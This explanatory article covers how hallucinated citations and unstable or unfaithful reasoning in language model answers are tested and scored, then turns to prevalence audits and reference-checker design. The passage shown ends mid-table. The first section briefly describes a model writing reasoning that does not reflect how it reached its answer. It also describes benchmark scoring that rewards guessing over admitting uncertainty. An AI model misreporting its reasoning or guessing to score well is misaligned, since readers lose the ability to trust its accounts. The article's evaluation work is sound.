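# Diagnostic tests for hallucinated citations and unstable reasoning in language model outputs

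## What can be tested in a model's answer, and how is a test scored?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of text, and *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to adjust the model's parameters until it assigns as much probability as possible to each token that actually comes next. To answer a question, the trained model computes probabilities for the next token, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. It does not look up references in a library catalogue during this process. References have a rigid form (surnames, year, title, journal) that recurs throughout the training text, but any one reference may occur there once or never. A model can therefore produce a correctly formatted citation to a work that does not exist, so correct formatting is not evidence that the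 cited work is real.

A hallucination is content that a model presents as fact although it is false or has no basis in any source. One kind is a fabricated reference, which cites a work that does not exist. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. They got three different titles, all plausible for a machine learning thesis, but none had the right title or year. They also derive a rough lower bound for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a newly trained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", so guessing gives a higher expected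 score. Web search helps, but models with real search results still made up 3–13% of the web addresses they cited, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

### Six questions about one answer

"Hallucination" covers several different faults, and a test that catches one of them can be blind to the others. Take this answer, invented for the purpose, about a town that is invented too:

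> The bridge at Eastmere opened in 1931. Work began in 1929 and took two years (Pell, 2004, *The Bridges of Eastmere*).

In the first case, Pell's book exists, it gives those dates, and the dates are correct. The later cases change one thing at a time.

1. Does the cited work exist? Pell never wrote such a book. The bridge did open in 1931 all the same, so this is a true claim with a fabricated source. (Strictly, the next two questions lapse in this case, since there is no book to compare anything with.)
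2. Are its details right? The book exists but came out in 2007. A wrong author, year, venue or identifier in a citation to a real work is a metadata error.
3. Does it support the claim? The citation is exact, but Pell writes about stonework and gives no dates. Source support holds only if the source states or implies the claim.
4. Is the claim true? Pell does give 1929 and two years, but Pell misread the town's records and the bridge opened in 1932. The model answers 1931 however often and in whatever words anyone asks. This is a stable false answer, and it comes with a real, correctly cited, supporting source.
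5. Does the answer stay the same when someone asks differently? Put the question as "In which year did traffic first cross the Eastmere bridge?" and the model answers 1929. The original answer is as true and as well sourced as it was before.
6. Does the written reasoning reflect how the model reached the answer? The user had mentioned 1931 in passing; the model took the date from there and supplied the sum of 1929 and two afterwards. Every statement is correct, but this is not faithful reasoning, which is written reasoning that reflects what determined the answer.

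The line between existence and details is less clear in practice than in Eastmere. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits 111 million references in scientific papers and treats existence as yes or no, decided by title. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) presents a checker with a third verdict, "potential", for nicknames and transliterated names, non-academic sources that no bibliographic index covers, and minor details that no public record contains. Both choices seem right for their purpose. Existence is a yes-or-no fact, but a search can be inconclusive, and a tool that may get a paper rejected needs a way to report that. Zhao and colleagues only want a total, so they can measure how many references went unmatched before language models came into use and subtract that number.

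Labels also differ from paper to paper. Li and colleagues' "hallucinated" class includes real articles cited with the wrong year, which are metadata errors in the terms above. *CiteAudit* (2026) also counts wrong years as hallucinations, though it allows for the gap between a preprint and its final version. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) draws a finer distinction between field values with no traceable origin and values that belong to another real paper. This helps with diagnosis, because a value from another paper suggests that the system retrieved the wrong record, which a better search step might prevent.

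In *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks define hallucination, Belikova and Rykov (2026) note that a statement can be correct yet absent from the designated source, or present in the source yet false. A real source may also fail to support the claim it is cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write research reports with citations, then fetched each cited page and checked it against the sentence that cited it. For GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% of the pages were on topic, but the cited pages supported only 48% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of supported claims, at 77%.

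That last figure measures source support, though Onweller and colleagues call it factual accuracy. Their model judge (a language model used to grade another model's output) compared each claim only with the cited page, so a true claim could fail. Uncertain judgments also counted as failures, which probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are.

Stable false answers are also common enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly, sampled 15 more answers to each, and counted an error as stable if all 15 matched the first answer in meaning. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models from 2024, unstable errors became much rarer as the models grew, while stable ones held steady or rose slightly. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) report a similar pattern across 16 models, including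 the newer GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On some benchmark questions, wrong answers persisted when the surrounding context changed, while on others, right answers did not. This evidence is weaker because they split the questions at the median accuracy and median stability, so "wrong" means only that the models did worse on a question than on a typical one.

### What each test needs

Whether a test can address a question depends mostly on what the tester has to hand.

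A reference checker compares a citation with bibliographic databases or the web to test whether the work exists and whether the citation describes it correctly. Checking whether a claim is true also requires outside records, such as an encyclopedia or search results, and these have to be current because a statement that was correct last year may no longer be. Belikova and Rykov therefore attach a date to the world knowledge against which a benchmark judges a claim.

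Source support can be tested when the text of the cited work, or a document the user provided, is available. Usually an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, or a model judge makes the comparison. This test would correctly pass the Eastmere answer in which Pell misread the records, because the book does contain the claim. The test is predictably less reliable when the text is unavailable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a benchmark of 6,350 miscitations on which verification was near perfect for accessible papers but fell to 66–80% for papers behind a paywall.

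Some tests need only several of the model's own answers. Repeating the same prompt measures resampling consistency, the agreement among the answers. Changing the wording or surroundings but not the task measures cross-context consistency. Both tests are appealing largely because they need no library of sources and work on commercial models that outsiders cannot inspect. However, they directly measure only stability, and truth has to be inferred from it. Belikova and Rykov call consistency only an indirect proxy for factual support. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a model that has learned a falsehood from its training text can be "confidently wrong", with little uncertainty and high agreement among its answers.

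The remaining tests use the model's internal states. These include hidden states, which are the arrays of numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text, and attention maps, which record how heavily each token draws on the others. A common design is the probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to distinguish the hidden states behind right answers from those behind wrong ones. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, describes several variants, including a probe that estimates from a single answer how much a batch of answers would have varied, so the tester does not need to sample the batch. All these tests require the tester to be able to run the model. The literature calls them white-box tests, and calls tests that use only text black-box. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) explains that grey-box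 tests fall between the two, using the token probabilities that many commercial services expose.

No database can settle whether written reasoning is faithful, since the fact at issue is what happened inside the model.

### Counting right and wrong flags

A test may count references, claims, marked stretches of text or whole answers, and scores based on different units are not comparable. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the unit of annotation and its metric.

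Suppose the items are references, and a checker goes through 1,000 of them, of which 100 are faulty. The counts are invented.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Checker passes it | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If 100 of 1,000 items are faulty, the base rate, which is the share of all items that are faulty, is 10%. If a checker flags 80 of the faulty items and 45 of the 900 sound ones, its precision, the share of flagged items that are faulty, is 80 of 125, or 64%. Its recall, the share of faulty items that are flagged, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of sound items that are flagged, is 5%.

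Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. In the table, 36% of the flags are false alarms, but the checker flags only 5% of the sound references. Precision also drops as faults become rarer, even if the checker works exactly as before and its false positive rate stays the same. This matters because fabricated references are rare in real papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that they made up 0.39% of references in preprints on the arXiv server in August 2025. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 93.5% in the table, but a checker that never flagged anything would still score 90%.

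Interpreting a headline number requires knowing which of these measures it is. Li and colleagues report that their checker caught 97.1% of 957 references from papers that two conferences had rejected for fabricated citations. Every reference in that set was fabricated, so the figure is a recall and does not measure how often the checker flags sound references. Their separate benchmark can be used to measure that, because it mixes sound citations with deliberately altered ones.

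Many tests give each answer a score, and the user picks a threshold below which to distrust it. A stricter threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms, so precision and recall depend on the threshold chosen. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the test scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance.

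An AUROC below 0.5 means that the test tends to rate errors as more reliable than correct answers. Tan and colleagues tried semantic entropy, which measures the spread of a model's sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on unstable errors, and between 0.36 and 0.54 on stable ones. They selected the stable errors for showing no spread, while some correct answers vary a little, so low scores were almost certain. Probes on hidden states also did worse on the stable errors, and this result is more informative because the selection does not handicap them as directly. For one Llama model, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

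AUROC looks only at order. If a test offers its scores as probabilities, one also wants to know whether answers that it rates at 90% are right nine times in ten. Calibration error measures this. The usual version, for which *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) gives the formula, sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

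calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, and the calibration error is their average, 0.1. The result depends on how many bins the answers are grouped into. A useless test can also score well on calibration error. If a model is right 95% of the time and gives 95% confidence for every answer, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

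Wu and colleagues found something close to this on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The models' stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.191, almost the same as the 0.189 for the cross-context measure that Wu and colleagues propose. But stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.542, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance, while the cross-context measure had an AUROC of 0.722.

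## How common are references that do not exist?

When researchers ask language models for a list of references, the models invent between one in seven and nearly all of them. In finished scientific papers, the share of invented references is mostly well below 1%, largely because authors find most of their references in other ways and check some of those a model gives them.

### What models produce when asked

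In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science. Each prompt named a field and required 10, 20 or 30 references in a fixed format. The team searched bibliographic databases and the web for every title, and counted a reference as invalid if they found no nearly identical title. Of 331,809 references, 50.3% were invalid. The rate was lowest for DeepSeek-V3.1, at 14.23%, and highest for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, at 94.93%. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search seems sound, since the team checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and confirmed that 392 were invalid.

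The rate also varied by field and by the date of the reference. Averaged over the models, it ranged from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries. About 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, presumably because the models had seen few or no papers from 2025 in training.

These rates are probably higher than most users would see. The prompt demanded 30 references, so the models could not give a shorter list, and no author checked the references before they were counted. The prompt also contributed to at least one result, since Grok 4 Fast failed on every reference in artificial intelligence, mostly by combining the titles of papers that the prompt had given as examples. Xu and colleagues call their rates a controlled baseline and warn against reading them as real-world prevalence. The models are also no longer new, as the latest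 of the 13 came out in September 2025.

The review *AI-assisted peer review* reports results from an older study, Walters and Wilder (2023), which examined 636 citations in 84 literature reviews written by ChatGPT. The share of fabricated citations was 55% with GPT-3.5 and 18% with GPT-4. GPT-5's 51% does not show that OpenAI's models got worse after GPT-4, because writing a literature review is a different task from filling a quota of references in a named subfield.

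Xu and colleagues ran their prompts with web search on and off and found no consistent difference in how often the models gave nonexistent references. But they reached the models through a third-party service and acknowledge that its search setting may not have activated the vendors' own search tools, so their result is weak evidence that search does not help.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* used the vendors' own search tools but set an easier task. It gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and lead author of 931 real papers and asked for each paper's BibTeX entry, a structured record from which typesetting software builds a reference list. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. The other 49% had errors in the metadata of real papers that the prompt had named, so this is not a rate of fabricated references. Most of the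 errors were missing fields, which made up 10.1% of all fields scored. Another 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were invented and 1.0% came from some other paper.

The study shows that search has limits. The models got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers but 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, although all three ran a search for more than 97% of these recent papers. The accuracy of page numbers fell from 93% to 41%. The study interprets this as a sign that the models still rely on what they memorised in training. Another possibility is that search engines had not yet indexed the newest papers well, which is the study's own explanation for a drop between 2025 and 2026. When the models revised their entries against records fetched from publishers' data, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%.

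The fabrication rate can depend heavily on which references are counted, as a small medical test shows. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers classified every reference that five systems gave in answers about an operation on children. OpenEvidence, a service built for medical questions, gave 47 references, all verifiable. DeepSeek gave 39, of which 13 (33%) were fabricated. Another 20 were mentions of "guidelines" too vague to look up, and excluding them raises the fabricated share to 68% (13 of 19). Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 references were similarly vague.

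### Counting the excess in finished papers

The largest audit of finished documents is by Zhao and colleagues. They took references from three servers for preprints (papers posted before peer review): arXiv for physics, mathematics and computing, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for the social sciences, law and humanities. They added a 10% sample of recent journal articles from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. Then they searched for each cited title in large scholarly indexes and, as a last resort, in Google Scholar.

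Some titles always fail to match, because the text is garbled or the work is too obscure for the indexes. The share that failed stayed roughly level until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Zhao and colleagues subtract this share, which includes their own method's mistakes, to get the excess.

| Collection | Estimated share of references hallucinated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
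| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

An estimated 146,932 hallucinated references entered the four collections in 2025, assuming the trends continued through the last months of the year.

The design estimates the total number of hallucinated references but can't identify which ones they are. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that 100 of every 10,000 references failed to match before language models and 140 fail now. The excess is 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%, but the data don't show which 40 of the 140 are hallucinated. An unmatched reference picked at random has a 40 in 140 chance, about 29%, of belonging to the excess. Zhao and colleagues reason in the same way when they compare researchers who wrote affected papers with other researchers. They give each unmatched reference a probability of being hallucinated rather than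 classifying it as hallucinated or not.

Hand-checking confirms that an unmatched title is poor evidence against an individual author. Xu and colleagues also ran their software over 56,381 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at eight leading conferences in machine learning and computer security. It flagged 2,530 references, which sixteen assistants spent about a month trying to trace. They found that 1,301 were real papers, 490 were websites, code repositories and other non-academic sources, and another 136 were real papers cited with wrong details. They could not trace the other 603, or 24% of those flagged.

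Zhao and colleagues call their estimate conservative, with some reason. An invented work passes their check if its title matches a real one. It also passes if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, even when no copy can be found. Xu and colleagues found such a case, a supposed 2018 article on detecting hardware tampering that a small group of researchers kept citing. Xu's team counted it as non-existent because the journal's archive does not contain it. The Google Scholar rule will let more invented references through as authors copy them from one another's papers.

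The estimate could instead be too high if authors had begun to cite more works that the indexes cover badly, such as very recent preprints, because the excess would then grow without any invented references. This seems unlikely to explain a rise in four quite different collections at once, but the method cannot rule it out for any single collection.

The typical affected paper is an otherwise normal one with a bad reference or two. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references failed to match rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share in which at least half failed rose by 0.1 points. This pattern also helps explain why the rate is 0.39% on arXiv when laboratory rates are 20% or 50%. If a model invents one reference in five and nobody checks its output, authors need to take only 2% of their references from the model to produce the arXiv rate.

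In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 39 of 94 researchers said they paste in BibTeX entries without checking them, and 23 of 30 reviewers said they do not go through reference lists thoroughly. The sample is small, and because the answers are self-reported, any bias probably makes the respondents seem more careful than they are.

Moderators and journals catch only some of the non-existent references in submitted papers. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. In August 2025, the hallucination rate in these manuscripts was 2.2%, or 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But moderators, who do not set out to audit references, reject so few submissions that an estimated 78.8% of non-existent references got through. The team also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, and found that 85.3% of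 the hallucinated references remained. This second figure covers only preprints that were later published, so it leaves out any that editors rejected because of their references.

### Checking references one at a time

Topaz and colleagues (2026), in a letter to *The Lancet*, checked references in the openly licensed part of PubMed Central from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. They used only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the PubMed database. Their software compared the title in each citation with the record under that number. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) that the system then filtered out harmless mismatches and searched four databases for the remaining titles. The team recorded an error in the reference if the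 work turned up under another number, and a fabrication if it turned up nowhere.

Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 were fabricated, and these appeared in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 it was one paper in 458, and among papers from the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

Unlike the excess method, this one flags individual references. The team put its precision at 91%, so roughly one flag in eleven is wrong. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the validation estimated precision but not recall, so nobody knows how many fabrications the method misses. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacks "considerable details about the methods" (*One in 277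 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026), though the team had validated the approach on 500 records.

Topaz and colleagues' check probably has low recall, judging by Zhao and colleagues' estimates. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. They checked an average of about 39 references per paper, so around 0.013% of references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 is 0.27%, about twenty times as high. They also estimate that twice as many invented references entered the archive in that month as Topaz and colleagues identified in three years.

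Part of the gap must come from the identifiers. A work that does not exist has no PubMed number, so an invented reference can enter the audit only if it carries another paper's number. A reader commenting under the Retraction Watch article suggested that publishers' matching software attaches these numbers by mistake, and that the most blatant fakes are among the references the audit left out. This is only a guess, but it is numerically possible. The audit left out 23% of all references, and about 1.1% of those would have to be invented to account for the whole gap, which is a high rate but still below SSRN's. The two teams also drew on different parts of PubMed Central, and an excess can include things other than invented references, so the true figure may well lie between the two estimates.

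Zhao and colleagues cite smaller counts from artificial intelligence conferences. GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, reported 100 hallucinated citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports about 300 papers with hallucinated references at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. These counts show that such references can get through peer review at selective venues, but they are a poor guide to science in general because researchers who publish there use language models more than most.

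### Did language models cause the rise?

Neither large audit observed how authors obtained their references. Topaz and colleagues say they could not determine the cause, and they name possibilities other than language models, including paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts), deliberate misconduct and changes in what the archive indexes. Their timing argument is also imprecise. They reason that the effect should appear from mid-2024 because models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023 and journals take 100 to 200 days to publish. But if the delay is counted from ChatGPT's release, the effect should have appeared about a year earlier.

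Zhao and colleagues also date the steepest rise to mid-2024. They suggest that the delay reflects the arrival of search features and research assistants that compile citations automatically. At the conferences that Xu and colleagues studied, the share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. Xu and colleagues tentatively attribute this rise to software agents that write whole sections. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested either.

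The rise is largest where other signs point to language model use, which is the better evidence that the models contribute to it. Zhao and colleagues used the wording of abstracts to estimate how heavily each arXiv subfield uses language models, and that estimate correlates with the hallucination rate at 0.44. Individual papers show the same pattern. This is not proof, since a hurried author might both use a chatbot and carelessly copy references from elsewhere. But given the timing, the spread across fields and the known tendency of models to invent references, it is hard to think of another cause that would explain most of the increase.

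None of this carries over to an individual case. People were citing non-existent works long before chatbots could write references. Xu and colleagues found a paper at a 2022 security conference, held before ChatGPT's release, that cites a non-existent article from another conference's proceedings. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports that Ansari (2026) classified 100 fabricated citations from NeurIPS 2025 papers and found several wrong fields in every one. A typing mistake usually affects one field, so errors in several suggest more than a typing mistake. However, the BibTeX study also reports that author, title and venue tend to go wrong together when a model asked about one real paper returns the details of another, so several wrong fields do not prove that the cited work does not exist.

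### Court filings

Outside science, the best-known tally is Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about material that AI made up. Charlotin is a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. The database had 1,600 cases in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software vendor. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), which is more recent, gives the total only as more than 2,000 and reports that most cases involve people representing themselves.

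Each entry in Charlotin's database is a legal decision, which may concern a single false quotation or a brief full of invented cases. Charlotin describes the contents as typically fake citations, but also other AI-generated arguments. He includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and excludes fake citations with no link to AI.

The list also depends on what people notice and send in. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a law blog, gives three reasons to expect an undercount. Many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges do not mention all of those they notice, and most American decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings never reach the databases that Charlotin and his contributors can search. Some of the growth since June may reflect judges and contributors looking harder. Nobody has counted the filings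 in which an invented case could have appeared, so the database cannot provide a rate to compare with those for scientific papers.

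## How does a reference checker decide whether a cited work exists?

A reference checker searches for a record that resembles the citation, compares the two, and decides whether they match closely enough. No catalogue contains every published work, so a search cannot settle directly whether a cited work exists. The verdict depends on how accurately the tool parses the citation, where it searches, and how much difference it allows.

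CiteTracer, the checker that Li and colleagues built, extracts the reference list from a paper, splits each reference into fields, retrieves candidate records, compares the fields and gives a verdict. Other checkers go through much the same stages but carry them out differently, and some of those differences determine whether a false citation passes.

### Reading the reference list

A BibTeX file stores the title, authors and year in separate fields, but a PDF mostly stores characters and their positions on the page, so software has to work out where one reference ends and the next begins.

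CiteTracer first uses an optical character recognition model to outline each reference on an image of the page and transcribe it. A second model corrects the transcription against a cropped picture of the reference and fills in fields including title, authors, venue, year, identifiers and pages. It also rejoins references split across two columns or pages. Its instructions are to keep a closing "et al." as the last entry in the author list, because a later stage might otherwise treat a shortened list as one with authors missing.

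The second model makes a large difference. Given the same transcriptions, a parser with fixed rules got 85.6% of author lists right, while a language model got 98.2%. Adding the picture raised accuracy from 96.5% to 98.5% for titles and from 93.1% to 96.5% for identifiers.

Poor extraction can make a checker flag many real papers as nonexistent. In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) ran 5,514 citations from 50 survey papers about AI through an automated pipeline and classed 939 of them, or 17%, as "phantoms". By İlter's breakdown, 78.5% of the phantoms were real papers that failed the check because the PDF extraction had garbled their text. Another 154 had a dead link, and only 48, or 0.9% of all the citations, were what İlter calls pure hallucinations. This breakdown is partly guesswork, because İlter sorted the phantoms by similarity scores and dead links and did not trace each paper.

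### Finding candidate records

CiteTracer searches in four steps, starting with the cheapest.

1. It looks in a local cache, which begins as a copy of DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and grows with every citation that the tool verifies.
2. If the reference contains a web address, an arXiv number or a DOI (a permanent code that publishers register for an article), it follows the link and reads the details of whatever work it finds there.
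3. It queries eight scholarly databases in parallel, including Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and PubMed, and keeps up to five records from each.
4. It turns the citation into a web search query and extracts bibliographic records from the results.

After each step, CiteTracer compares the citation with all the records it has gathered so far. It stops if the verdict is "real" and otherwise continues to the next step, so any other verdict becomes final only after the web search. This rule is sensible because one good record shows that a work exists, while an empty search may only mean that the tool has not yet looked in the right place. The rule also leaves three more steps to correct a mistaken "hallucinated" verdict from the first step, but none to correct a mistaken "real" verdict.

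Under such a rule, invented references take longest to check. In *CITECHECK*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) timed the retrieval stage of their checker, which also tries another source when one fails. Retrieval took an average of 6.3 seconds for correct references and 13.0 seconds for invented ones.

*CiteAudit* divides the work among five software agents, one each for extraction, memory, web search, scholarly search and judgment. It searches the web first, and checks Google Scholar and publishers' records only if the web evidence is insufficient. The memory agent converts the citation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and accepts the citation outright if its similarity to an already verified one exceeds 0.92. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a citation with one wrong title word could well pass if the correct version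 is already in memory. This step seems riskier than CiteTracer's cache, which only supplies a record that the citation still has to match.

CiteAnchor, an October 2026 checker described in *CITEANCHOR* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026), first decides whether a reference is to a paper, a book or a web resource, which determines where it looks. It searches scholarly databases for papers, and both those databases and Google Books for books. For web pages, it goes to the cited address, or to an archived copy if the page has gone. It uses Google and Google Scholar only when these sources produce no plausible record, and 87% of references in its main test did not need them.

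Tong and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing it, a procedure called ablation. They scored the results by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On 3,356 citations from real papers, the full system scored 0.841. The score fell to 0.734 without the search engines, 0.773 without the scholarly databases, and 0.761 when the system treated every reference as the same kind of source. CiteCheck, the checker by Khajavi and colleagues, lost 7 points out of 100 without web search. Databases and web search evidently find different works, so a checker that uses only one will miss some real works.

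### Why a similar title is not enough

A retrieved title rarely matches the cited one character for character, so many checkers score how similar they are. A common formula uses the edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other:

similarity = 100 × (1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer title)

İlter counts a citation as valid if the score is at least 85%, and as a phantom if it is below 50%.

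A citation might give the real title "Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" with "Measuring" in place of "Detecting". The real title has 72 characters including spaces, and the error changes five of them, so the similarity is 100 × (1 − 5/72), or about 93%. The citation passes the 85% threshold although the title is wrong. A title this long would pass with any ten single-character edits. Raising the threshold to 95% would catch "Measuring", but would also reject a correct title in which the PDF extraction had garbled four letters.

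The formula also rejects correct citations. Many authors leave out subtitles, so the audit by Zhao and colleagues might be cited as "LLM hallucinations in the wild", which has 30 characters. The full title continues with "Large-scale evidence from non-existent citations" and has 80. Adding the missing 50 characters takes 50 edits, so the similarity is only 37.5%. By İlter's thresholds, this reference to a real paper would count as a phantom unless its DOI or arXiv number confirmed it.

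CiteAnchor compares words instead of characters. One of its measures, containment, divides the number of shared words by the number of words in the shorter title. If two titles differ only by a subtitle, containment is 1, because every word of the shorter title occurs in the longer one. Containment does little about "Measuring", because eight of the nine words still match. CiteAnchor therefore sends borderline titles to a model judge.

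CiteCheck uses the edit-distance formula only to choose which record to compare with the citation, and reaches its verdict at a later stage. This seems right, because a 93% match is good evidence of which paper the author meant but not of whether the citation is correct.

### Comparing the fields

For each field, CiteTracer first removes differences that do not matter, such as capitals, punctuation and known abbreviations of conference names. It then records a match if the two values are identical, a missing field if either is empty, and a mismatch otherwise. It does not score similarity at this stage. If a single record matches every field that the citation gives, the tool accepts the citation without consulting a language model. A citation therefore cannot pass this test by taking its title from one paper and its authors from another.

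These fixed rules settled 61.7% of the citations in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. For the rest, a language model classifies the differences, such as whether two author lists name the same people with some first names cut to initials, the same people with a nickname, or different people.

Suppose the citation with "Measuring" also lists an author who had no part in the paper and gives a DOI that belongs to a different paper. No title check can detect either error. Comparing the authors reveals the first, because the citation contains a surname that is not in the record. Comparing the identifiers reveals the second. CiteTracer retrieves the wrong paper when it follows the DOI, but when it searches the databases by title, it finds the intended paper, which has a different DOI.

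The table shows the verdict that each tool's published rules imply if the citation contains only one of these errors.

| Error | İlter's pipeline | CiteTracer | *CiteAudit* | CiteCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Measuring" for "Detecting" | Valid, at 93% | Hallucinated (title) | Fake | Minor error |
| One author swapped | Valid, as it does not compare authors | Hallucinated (authors) | Probably real | Minor error |
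| DOI of another paper | Valid, at 100% | Hallucinated (identifier) | Probably real | Probably minor error |

İlter's pipeline does worst when the DOI is wrong. It checks the DOI before the title and treats any DOI that leads to a working page as proof that the citation is valid. If a citation contains all three errors, its score therefore rises from 93% to 100%.

*CiteAudit*'s judge rejects a citation to an academic work if even one content word in the title has changed. It is more lenient about authors, ignoring their order and rejecting a list only if hardly any surnames match or a substantial part of the list has been replaced, so one swapped name may pass. Its prompt includes the title, authors, venue and year but no identifier, so the judge would probably miss a wrong DOI, even though the formal definition of the task includes identifiers. CiteTracer counts even a change in author order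 as an error. That is reasonable for a tool that checks whether a citation gives proper credit, but author order has no bearing on whether the work exists.

A working identifier is weak evidence that a cited work exists. Tong and colleagues examined 171 false citations that they could not trace to any one real work. Of these, 39 had an arXiv number, and 35 of the numbers led to a real paper, though never to one with the cited title. This is probably because arXiv numbers its papers consecutively, so an invented number in the right format usually belongs to a real paper. To guard against this, CiteCheck has a second model review the first model's verdict when an arXiv number or web search leads to a paper with a very different title. The second model is told that a matching link does not make a citation correct. Without this review, CiteCheck's average F1 over its three classes fell from 88.7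 to 84.7.

Records can also be wrong, particularly in databases that collect their data from elsewhere and may have incomplete author lists. CiteAnchor therefore checks an apparent author error against a primary source, such as arXiv or Crossref, when it can. It counts additional authors as an error only if their names are absent from two independent records. This should protect careful authors from false accusations, but it probably also misses some real errors.

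### Twelve codes and three verdicts

CiteTracer gives each citation one of twelve codes, which fall into three classes.

| Class | Codes |
|---|---|
| Real | R1: exact match; R2: differences of format only, such as initials or an abbreviated venue; R3: author list shortened with "et al." |
| Potential | P1: an author's nickname or another spelling of the name; P2: a non-academic source, such as a blog post or code repository; P3: a volume, page range, publisher or location that no database confirms or contradicts |
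| Hallucinated | H1: wrong title; H2: wrong authors; H3: wrong venue; H4: wrong year; H5: wrong identifier; H6: a volume, page range, publisher or location that a database contradicts |

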